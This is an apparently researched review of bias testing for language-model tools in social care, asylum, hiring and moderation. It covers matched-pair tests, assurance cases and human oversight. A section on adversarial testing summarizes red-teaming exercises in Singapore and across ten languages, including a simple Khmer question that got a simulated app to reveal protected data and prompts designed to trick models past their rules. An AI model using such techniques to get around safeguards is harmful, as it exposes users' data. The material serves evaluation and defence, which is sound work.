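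A model might reasonably word a recommendation to seek help differently for a Chinese speaker, particularly where people attach shame to mental illness. Rating the same severe post as milder in Chinese is harder to defend, because a screening service that did so might not offer the person help at all. Xu and Hu suggest that Chinese training text could carry more stigma, and both models gave more stigmatizing answers in Chinese on most of the questionnaires the researchers tried. But the correct labels came from an English dataset, and the researchers didn't have Chinese clinicians label the translated posts independently, so some of the apparent underestimates of severity may reflect different ways of describing distress.

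One study found that AI adapted therapy material for another culture at least as well as a psychologist. In *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques* (Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson, 2026), an AI system and a Syrian-born psychologist each translated two Swedish therapy exercises into Arabic and adapted them. The 128 raters were Arabic-speaking immigrants and refugees, or their children, almost all living in Sweden, Denmark and Germany. They did not know who had written each text. They rated the AI's texts as more culturally relevant in the first round, but there was no difference in the second. They found the AI's and the psychologist's texts similarly acceptable in both rounds.

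The comparison involved only one psychologist and two short exercises, and it measured readers' impressions rather than whether the therapy worked. The prompt also gave the AI eight aspects of culture to consider, including metaphors, goals and context, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that models overlook cultural problems when nobody points them out. It suggests that a model can do well when a specialist specifies what to adapt and readers from the community judge the output.

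### How a summary can change a judgment of need

In social care, researchers have mainly tested language models for summarizing records. An older person's file may cover decades, and the social worker or manager who decides how much help to provide may not have time to read all of it. A short summary has to leave out most of the file. If it leaves out different things for men and women, it can change how much help a person seems to need, even if everything in it is true.

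*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested four models on real records of 617 older people from a London council. Each model summarized two versions of every record, identical except for the person's sex. Two of the models, from 2019, served as benchmarks and showed some differences between the male and female versions. The other two were small versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024.

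Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Gemma used about 5% more words on physical health and 8% more on mental health in men's summaries than in women's. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Gemma described one 84-year-old man living alone as having a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. When the sex in the same record was changed, it described the woman as independent "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man's summary mentioned delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications".

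Someone reading these summaries might reasonably visit the man first or approve more hours of care for him. The hidden value judgment is whether to emphasize a person's illnesses or how well that person is coping. Either emphasis could be suitable, but a council that used both would need a reason other than the person's sex for choosing between them. This is unequal treatment, and nothing in the study suggests that it favors one society's values over another's.

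Rickman also checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men. Across all four models, only 18 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the record, so the difference between men's and women's summaries came mainly from omissions in the women's. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements would have missed nearly all of that difference. Rickman considered measuring bias with a program that rates how positive a text is, but excluded it because it gave different scores to records that differed only in the person's sex.

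The summaries were based on real records, but they were experimental and nobody used them to allocate care. Rickman expects that a face-to-face assessment would correct some of the false impressions, but not all. The Llama 3 result shows that the problem is avoidable, at least for sex and for records of under 500 words. A council that relied on a general claim about "language models" could reject Llama 3 or trust Gemma by mistake.

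### Hiring

Models do not always penalize disadvantaged groups in hiring, contrary to a common expectation. Arcuschin and colleagues' matched-pair tests found small biases, mostly in favor of women and minority applicants. Rao and colleagues found no significant difference by caste or region when they changed the names.

A preference for minority applicants is still unequal treatment, and it may also be an ethical bias. People who think employers should give these applicants extra help might call it a fair correction, while those who think each application should be judged on its own would call it discrimination. The matched pairs show that the preference exists, but they can't show which view is right.

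The clearest sign of possible cultural bias in hiring is the gap Rao and colleagues found between scores for Indian and British transcripts. Those scores depend on an unstated judgment about what a good candidate sounds like. Checking that judgment would require evidence of how well the candidates later did their jobs, which the transcripts don't contain. If British candidates scored higher for storytelling, for example, an employer would still need to know whether storytelling matters in the job. These results all come from tests and don't show whether recruiters would act on such scores.

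### Asylum interviews

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for asylum, piloted two language model tools on real asylum cases between May and December 2024. One summarizes interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarizes official information about conditions in applicants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on the pilots.

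Officials who used the interview summaries recorded 334 cases, and a comparison group recorded 95. The summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups. Before officials saw the summaries, technical specialists had read every one and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The finding on decision quality therefore applies only to summaries that people had already checked.

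Few officials gave their opinions of the tool, and those opinions were mixed. Of the 26 who answered the first-phase survey, 77% agreed that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. The published evaluation doesn't include that figure.

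The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledges that the pilot was too small to test fully for differences between groups. The result is therefore inconclusive about fairness. The evaluation also didn't report testing whether the summaries made applicants seem more or less believable. A cultural assumption could do the most damage there, because many asylum claims depend on credibility, as applicants often can't bring documents that prove what happened to them.

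An asylum applicant might call the same man "my brother" at one point and "my uncle's son" at another, because in the applicant's community the word for brother also covers cousins. An official who reads the full interview may find the explanation a few lines later. A summary that keeps both descriptions but omits the explanation makes the account look contradictory. The summary might still pass an accuracy check, because the applicant did say both things. An official who doubted the summary would have to search the transcript, because the summary gives no references to it.

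The tools' status has changed since the pilots. In an undated answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said that the Home Office had not yet put the interview tool into operational use. By June 2026, Alsherif and Deen (2026) had stated in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the Home Office was using both tools, possibly unlawfully, and that the interview tool ran on GPT-4o. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights and opposes the tools. GPT-4o is far more capable than the OpenAI model whose summaries Johnson and colleagues examined. A similar test on asylum interviews would show whether GPT-4o preserves applicants' meaning.

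### Content moderation

Platforms and chatbot companies use models to detect messages that may hurt someone. People in different regions disagree about what is offensive, so a moderation model has to apply some people's standard over others'. It may also apply different standards in different languages. A model trained on little text in a language may interpret it poorly, but a model can be more lenient in one language than another even when it interprets both well.

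Xu and Hu's second test helps distinguish these explanations, because English and Chinese both have plenty of training text. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B read conversations between a user and a chatbot about a fictional person with mental health difficulties, and labeled each as stigmatizing or not. GPT-4o detected 46.6% of the stigmatizing conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese. Qwen3-32B detected 54.7% in English and 44.1% in Chinese. When the models flagged a conversation, they were right at least 92% of the time in both languages.

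For every 1,000 stigmatizing conversations, Qwen3 would therefore miss about 453 in English and 559 in Chinese. This looks like a cultural bias toward tolerating more stigma in Chinese, but translation may account for some of the difference. Xu and Hu used machine translation and checked a sample by hand. They found a difference in the same direction with a second translation method, though its size varied. Experts had judged the English conversations, and a Chinese reader might not find exactly the same ones stigmatizing.

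The gap between languages is also small compared with the number of conversations that both models missed in English. A platform that only made its Chinese results equal to its English ones would still miss about half of the harmful messages. In languages with little training text, a model could both understand messages poorly and apply a different standard, and a low detection rate alone would not show which was responsible. The researchers tested the models on translated examples and did not examine a platform's actual decisions.

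### Where there was a right answer

The cases differ in how much a tester can check without first settling a question of values.

| Task | What a tester can check | What remains a judgment | Bias found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a brain scan | Whether the choice follows the local guideline | Whether the guideline strikes the right balance | Cultural |
| Diagnosing from an image | Whether the diagnosis is correct | Little | Unequal treatment, with some prompts |
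| Recommending mental health assessment | Whether identity changes the advice | When identity is medically relevant | Unequal treatment |
| Rating depression in two languages | Whether the ratings match | Whose clinicians set the standard | Probably cultural |
| Summarizing care records | Whether illnesses are missing | Which facts deserve emphasis | Unequal treatment, in Gemma |
| Scoring job interviews | Whether names change the score | What a good candidate sounds like | Possibly cultural |
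| Summarizing asylum interviews | Whether statements match the transcript | Whether the account seems credible | Not adequately tested |
| Detecting stigma | Whether flags match experts' labels | What counts as stigma | Probably cultural |

None of these studies shows that a biased output changed what happened to a real person. The asylum pilot came closest, because officials were deciding real claims, but it was too small to detect most differences between groups. The tests give good reason to expect harm if organizations use some of these models without checking them, but they are poor evidence of how much harm has already occurred.

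Errors are easier to find, and often easier to fix, when a case has a known right answer. Bazerbachi and colleagues could count how often each model followed the wrong guideline, then supply the correct text and count again. Without a right answer, a tester can still compare two versions of a case, but the comparison can't show which version got the better output or reveal a fault that affects both equally. For example, ChatGPT Health showed no significant difference by race but underrated more than half of emergencies. Similarly, a summary tool could describe men and women identically while making both seem healthier than they are.

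Many tasks are partly checkable. A council can compare a summary with the original record and confirm that no diagnosis is missing, as Rickman did. But it can't look up how prominently the summary should mention that a woman with several illnesses is managing on her own. Council staff have to decide that, preferably with people who know what an 84-year-old tends to mean when she tells a social worker she is "managing".

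## What to test before a sensitive use, and how to argue that it is enough

Council staff can judge how a summary should describe a woman who says she is "managing", but the council must first decide whether to use the summary tool. Testing, audit and assurance each support a different conclusion, though people often treat them as the same thing.

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with a standard. It can reveal a fault or estimate how often the fault occurs in similar cases. An audit is an examination, usually by someone independent, of whether a system or an organization meets stated criteria. An auditor could confirm that a council had repeated Rickman's test of summaries for men and women, but the test might still be wrong for the council's residents. Assurance is the wider work of giving people good reason to trust a system for a particular purpose.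 It often results in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use and setting. Engineers have long written such arguments for railways and nuclear plants.

### An assurance case for a social care tool

English councils are adopting these tools quickly. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes dozens of councils piloting software that records an assessment meeting, transcribes it and summarizes it in a standard form. *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (LSE, 2025) reports that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers.

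The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 authorities. Many welcomed the time that AI transcription tools saved them, but the Institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. The Institute's Imogen Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could give social workers much more time with the people in their care, but that unreviewed outputs could have serious consequences. A council that measured only the time saved would not find out about those consequences.

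Suppose a council with many residents of Bangladeshi origin wants to use such a tool. Its top claim might be: "This version of the tool is acceptable for summarizing assessment interviews with older residents of this borough, if the social worker who did the interview checks each summary before anyone uses it to decide on care." Each condition limits what the council has to prove. For example, the claim doesn't cover children, other boroughs or the supplier's next version.

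| Claim under the top claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries keep the facts that affect need | Trained readers compare 200 summaries with the recordings | Missing falls or diagnoses |
| Sex, religion and ethnicity don't change a summary when the facts are the same | Matched-pair tests | A clear imbalance, or too few pairs to detect one |
| Summaries keep what residents meant | People from the borough's communities read summaries and transcripts | The tool takes polite understatement literally |
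| Results don't depend on one setting | Repeated runs with different instructions and lengths | Different results after a small change, or a new version of the model |
| Social workers correct the remaining errors | A trial with known errors in the summaries | Social workers approve faulty summaries |

The top claim depends on all five claims, so excellent factual accuracy can't make up for a failure on meaning. The last claim is about how staff behave, so testing the tool alone can't support it. The argument could fail even if all five claims were true. For example, residents might say less about incontinence or family quarrels when a machine is recording them, and even a perfect summary would then understate their needs. The council should therefore ask someone outside the project to look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

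To decide what is acceptable, the council also needs to compare the tool with social workers' own notes. Those notes leave things out and may have biases too, so the same readers should check a sample of them. If they omit more than the tool does, an imperfect tool could still be an improvement. The council should set the limits it will accept for omissions and imbalance before it sees the results. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose limits that the tool has already met.

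### How to build a matched-pair test

For the matched-pair tests, the council could copy the method that Rickman used. It starts from a formal definition called counterfactual fairness:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x)

Here A is a characteristic such as sex, X is everything else known about the person, and Ŷ is the system's output. The left side is the probability of output y for the person as they are. The right side is that probability if the characteristic alone had been different. The system is fair in this sense if the two sides are equal for every output.

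The definition suits a single number, such as an insurance premium, better than a page of text. Rickman therefore compared the topics, words and tone of the summaries. The procedure had five steps:

1. Choose real cases. Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older people and selected written assessments of 200 to 500 words.
2. Remove cases where the change would alter the facts. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or a history of mastectomy, for example.
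3. Create the second version. Llama 3 first copied each record, correcting typing errors, and then changed the person's sex. Rickman kept only pairs with matching numbers of sentences and of words in each sentence, apart from words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs.
4. Run the tool on both versions with the same settings. Rickman repeated this for six maximum summary lengths.
5. Compare the outputs and allow for the number of comparisons. Some of the many words in the summaries would differ by chance, so Rickman used a stricter standard of significance.

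The second step makes the comparison clean, but it removes some of the cases in which a person's sex matters most, so a council would have to check summaries of domestic violence cases in another way.

Comparing how often each word appears can reveal differences nobody thought to look for. Gemma used the word "text" 5,042 times in women's summaries and 2,726 times in men's, because it more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but finding out whether it affects anyone's care would take a separate study.

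A difference between two outputs is not always a fault. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), a study of matched questions about care for seriously ill people, graders first decided whether the two answers should be the same, and judged that they should in 91% of cases. They found bias at a rate of 26% overall and 34% for questions that varied only ethnicity. But some graders found bias significantly more often than others, so if a council uses only one grader, its result might depend on who that grader is.

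Testers can also use invented records, which protects people's privacy. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) applies Rickman's method to synthetic hospital notes. Language models change the patient's sex and compare the resulting discharge summaries. The test is easy to repeat, although the models that compare the summaries also need checking.

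Swapping names or religions can't detect a bias against a way of speaking, so the council should also vary how a person speaks. In one version of an interview, a woman could say, "I can't get upstairs without my son." In the other, she could say, "My son is very good, he always comes up with me." If people who know her community agree that both describe the same need, both summaries should record it. A tool that recorded a mobility problem only for the first version would have a cultural bias.

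### A worked example with 500 pairs

Suppose the council tests 500 pairs of interviews that differ only in whether the resident has an English or a Bangladeshi name. Care managers who don't know about the pairs read each summary and mark the case "urgent" or "not urgent". All the figures are invented.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same mark for both names | 440 |
| Urgent only with the English name | 40 |
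| Urgent only with the Bangladeshi name | 20 |

If the name made no difference, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and the 60 changed pairs would split into about 30 and 30. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that. If b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction, then:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67

If the name had no effect, an imbalance at least this large would occur about one time in 100 (p ≈ 0.01). The net difference is 20 of 500 pairs, or 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval: about 1 to 7 points). The council therefore has fairly good evidence of a difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

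The name may not have caused all 60 changes. A model can summarize the same interview differently each time, and a care manager can decide a borderline case either way. Running each interview twice with the same name would show how many changes to expect from this variation alone. Random changes should fall about equally in both directions, so they don't explain the imbalance.

The test also doesn't show which mark was right, or reveal faults that affect both versions equally. Even a real difference between the marks might not change anyone's care, because a social worker who had met the resident could overrule them.

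How to interpret the p-value also depends on what else the council tested. If names were one of ten characteristics tested, a common correction would require a p-value below 0.005, and this result would not be significant. With only 50 pairs and the same proportions, there would be four changes against residents with Bangladeshi names and two in their favor, giving a statistic of 0.67 and a p-value of about 0.41. The interval would run from roughly 5 points in their favor to 13 points against them, so "no significant difference" would be a poor reason to call the tool fair.

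### Local readers and changes of wording

To find out whether summaries keep what residents meant, the council needs readers who know how those residents speak. *JuICE* similarly used native speakers to mark open-ended text. The council could ask each reader to write down what help the resident seems to need after seeing only the summary, and again after reading the full transcript. If the second answer often describes greater need, the summaries are losing something important, even if every sentence in them is true.

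At least two people should read each case independently, and the council should record their disagreements instead of averaging their judgments. An older woman born in Sylhet and her grandson born in London may interpret the same remark differently. If all the readers are young graduates, the council will miss much of what other people would notice.

The council also needs to know whether its results hold when it makes small changes to the test. Survey scores for models can shift when a researcher reverses the answer options or rewords a question. For a summary tool, the council can change the order of topics in an interview, the maximum length of the summary, or an instruction such as "summarize this person's needs". The wording of the summaries will vary, but the council should worry if the imbalance between groups appears with one instruction and disappears with another, because it then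 can't tell what will happen when a social worker types a different one.

### Adversarial testing in Asia

These tests look for faults that someone has already thought of. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people search for inputs that make a system fail. The largest such exercise on culture took place in Singapore in late 2024. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran it with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and institutes in nine Asian countries, and described it in the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

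Fifty-four experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology took part in person. In workshops beforehand, they chose the biases that mattered most in their own countries, including some that a test designed in California might have missed. The Indian experts added caste to the organizers' list, and the South Koreans added physical appearance. The Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in Vietnam tends to work against the young.

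The participants then tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, without knowing which was which. They had to write as ordinary users would, not as hackers, and earned the most points when a single prompt was enough to elicit a biased answer. In one test, a participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, in line with local stereotypes.

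Participants flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and trained annotators confirmed 1,335 of them. Of the confirmed cases, 86.1% took only one prompt. Annotators confirmed 49.2% of the flagged responses in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that participants' language skills and other factors may have affected the result.

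Another reason for caution is that these percentages show only how often annotators agreed with a participant who had already seen a problem. They leave out responses that nobody flagged, so they are not failure rates. IMDA staff marked the English responses, while one annotator from each country marked those in the regional language. A stricter group of English annotators could produce the same gap even if the models were equally biased in every language.

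Some of the flagged responses are also debatable. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as too narrow, but IMDA notes that many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Other prompts forced a model to choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA suspects the models may have picked whichever group was named first, and recommends reversing the order to check.

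The exercise provides strong evidence that ordinary requests can produce biased answers, but only weak evidence of how often they do. It is still useful for an assurance case. The council could pay Bangladeshi residents and interpreters to look for interviews that the tool summarizes badly. One serious failure could defeat a claim in the assurance case, and the testers could build matched pairs from it to measure how common the problem is.

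IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that in the next round, more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make simulated apps reveal protected data. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but a simple question was enough in Khmer. This is a single case and concerns security rather than cultural bias, but it is a good reason to test a tool in every language its users speak.

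### Joint tests in ten languages

Governments have also been working out how to test models jointly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran a pilot led by American, British and Singaporean institutes. In a second exercise, members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The prompts covered privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, so the exercise tested safeguards against harmful requests rather than cultural values.

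On average, human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but on privacy, English results were worse than those in several other languages. These differences are rough estimates because most languages had few annotators and the results came from a single run.

The exercise is more useful for its evidence on how to test. A correctly translated prompt may still test something different. One prompt was meant to tempt a model into infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which evaluated the Cantonese responses for Hong Kong immigrants, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong. Annotators also found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided a direct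 "no", which would seem impolite, so a tester who counted only blunt refusals would miss some.

A language model also graded every response, and its verdicts differed from the human ones in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. In the full results, disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, compared with 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. An early summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), emphasized the problem in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, but a grader can evidently be unreliable in languages with plenty of training data too.

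The grader and the human annotator disagreed most often over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For instance, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained how and recommended consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this because of the warning, while the human annotator thought the details encouraged the test.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a third exercise, which moved on to AI agents and covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Neither it nor the later Singapore round focused on cultural bias.

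### Using a language model to mark the tests

A council with thousands of summaries to check may want to use an LLM judge to mark them. The evidence for doing so comes mostly from English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used such judges in other languages. In 23 of them, researchers had compared the judge with people or with known correct answers, but sometimes only in English, where a check was least necessary. Mendonca and colleagues, for example, built a judge for five languages but compared only its English results with human ratings. Fifteen of the 33 papers relied on a single family of models.

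A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same content in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested five models on equivalent material in 25 languages. Agreement between a model's verdicts across the languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Larger models and models trained for many languages were not reliably more consistent.

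The 2026 survey makes four recommendations:

- Check the judge against people in every language in which it will be used.
- Keep people involved in the evaluation, at least for a sample, and record who they are and what they know.
- Find out whether a simpler measure would work as well, and use it alongside the judge or instead of it.
- Test cultural and professional knowledge separately from language skill.

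For the care tool, the first recommendation means that good agreement on English interviews would not justify using the judge on Bengali ones. Under the third, a plain search would be preferable for finding diagnoses that appear in the record but not in the summary. The fourth matters most for interpreting what residents mean, since a judge could interpret every word of "my son always comes up with me" correctly and still not identify it as a request for help.

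Following all four would remove much of the saving from using a judge. A reasonable compromise is to have people mark a random sample in each language, as well as every case the judge flags as uncertain. The random sample is essential because a judge with the same assumptions as the tool won't flag the cases those assumptions affect.

### What standards and laws ask for

Official requirements mostly cover looking for bias and leave organizations to decide how much is too much. In July 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its voluntary Generative AI Profile. The profile lists harmful bias as a risk and suggests measuring performance for different demographic groups and red teaming with prompts that change a demographic detail. In July 2025 the White House called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the broader framework the profile accompanies.

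ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI systems, requires an organization to assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on individuals and society. An outside body can certify that the organization meets the standard. The certificate covers how the organization manages its AI systems, so it is not evidence that a particular summary tool treats residents fairly.

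New York City's hiring law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is much more specific. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent audit no more than a year old and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

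If a tool selects 30% of one group and 40% of the group it selects at the highest rate, the ratio is 0.75. The law sets no passing score. Its categories are also too broad to detect many cultural biases. Indian and Japanese applicants both count as Asian, so a tool that penalized an Indian way of answering interview questions could still have a high ratio for Asian applicants as a whole.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing culture directly. For high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, public services and asylum, developers must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must also reflect the geographical and social setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed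 a delay that could last until December 2027, so developers need to confirm which date applies to them.

The Act doesn't bind an English council, though it may bind a supplier that also sells in the EU. It exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, if they pose no significant risk, and a supplier might argue that a summary tool qualifies. But Gemma's summaries show that preparatory work can change how much help a person seems to need, so a council has good reason to run these tests even where no law requires them.

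## Whether human reviewers catch biased outputs

The council's case for its summary tool depends on social workers correcting whatever errors remain. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls human oversight effective only if it has a real, positive effect on outcomes, as opposed to being a formality. For a reviewer to have that effect on a biased output, four things must be true:

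1. The reviewer notices the bias.
2. The reviewer judges the matter better than the model does.
3. The reviewer has the time and power to change the output.
4. The reviewer changes it.

If each of the four premises were true 80% of the time, independently of the others, review would correct only about 41% of biased outputs. The second premise also matters for sound outputs, because a reviewer with worse judgment than the model may make them worse.

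### Advice that professionals knew might discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments testing these premises. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done as many sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned more if the people they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

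About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Both AIs were small statistical models, not language models. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

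The warning seems to have made little difference, since professionals followed the two AIs equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the AI's advice favored one applicant as strongly as possible, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. According to the team's fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the professionals also rated the two AIs as equally fair. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

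The advice nevertheless changed the overall pattern of choices.

| Advice | Effect on gender | Effect on nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Professionals favored women | German professionals favored Germans |
| Fair AI | The preference disappeared | German professionals still favored Germans |
| Generic AI | Male professionals favored men | The preference for Germans grew |

The two publications differ on how the generic AI affected gender bias. The 2024 paper says that it turned a bias against men into a bias against women. The fuller report's detailed results show this reversal among male professionals, but the report describes the overall effect as a smaller bias against men.

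The difference between gender and nationality may come from how much the professionals cared about each. They rated gender the least important characteristic, while Germans and Italians each said they preferred applicants from their own country. An AI that ignored gender could therefore change choices that people had no strong feelings about, but one that ignored nationality did not remove the preference they already had.

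The results also count against the second premise. Without AI, the professionals did no better than choosing applicants at random. Bankers with the generic AI got back about 110 points for every 100 they lent, and would have got back about 120 by always following its advice. The AI's advantage is probably exaggerated, because the researchers had trained it on results from the same applicants it graded. But in this experiment, the discriminatory advice was also the more profitable, which gave the professionals a reason to accept it.

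The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion is fair, but Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as averse to algorithms rather than too trusting of them. They often rejected useful advice, yet the generic AI still affected whom they chose. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A reviewer may have the formal power to reject an output but feel that doing so is not part of the job.

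### Choosing among equally qualified candidates

People followed biased advice much more closely in an American hiring experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so an attentive participant had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The other four candidates were all men, and their names and memberships of ethnic associations signaled their race.

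Participants first chose without AI, then with three sets of simulated recommendations. One set was even-handed. Another was moderately biased, with the amount of bias based on how real language models rank résumés. The third was severely biased, recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. After excluding unusable responses, the researchers analyzed 1,526 scenarios.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI advice or the advice was even-handed. When advice about high-status jobs was severely biased, they chose mostly from the favored group about 90% of the time, whichever group that was. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices were close to the AI's. When the AI favored white candidates for high-status jobs 74% of the time, for example, participants did so 75% of the time.

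Participants could distrust the AI's advice and still be influenced by it, which is evidence against the fourth premise. When the AI severely favored non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates.

The participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high status. Some took it before screening résumés and others afterward. Taking it first was associated with a shift of up to 13% toward candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the 13% figure is only suggestive. Participants' scores did not predict their choices. If taking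 the test first helps, it may do so by reminding people of stereotypes.

The experiment made it easy to go along with the AI. Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, following the advice never meant rejecting a better one. Each participant also saw only one set of severely biased recommendations, too few to reveal a pattern. The Italian and German professionals chose between applicants who differed in ways they cared about, which may be why they followed the advice so much less. Recruiters who have to choose quickly among similar candidates are probably in a situation closer to that of the American participants.

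Both experiments concern discrimination, and the person deciding could see the applicant's gender, nationality or race. Cultural assumptions, such as a preference for a British interview style, are rarely so visible. People would probably still tend to follow culturally biased advice, since this tendency does not seem to depend on which group the advice favors, but they are likely to find the bias harder to notice. Neither experiment tested cultural bias, so the 90% figure is not an estimate of how often reviewers would accept a cultural assumption.

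### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice when they have reason to reject it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them to. If a social worker hears a woman describe two falls but approves a summary that calls her independent, that is an error of commission. If the social worker doesn't ask about falls because the summary doesn't mention any, that is an error of omission.

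*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The gap was smaller for very experienced radiologists, who rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without one. The suggestions were simulated, and their error rate may be higher than that of a real product.

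Doctors also miss errors in text written by language models. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a test in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four replies contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of these unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error, but 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

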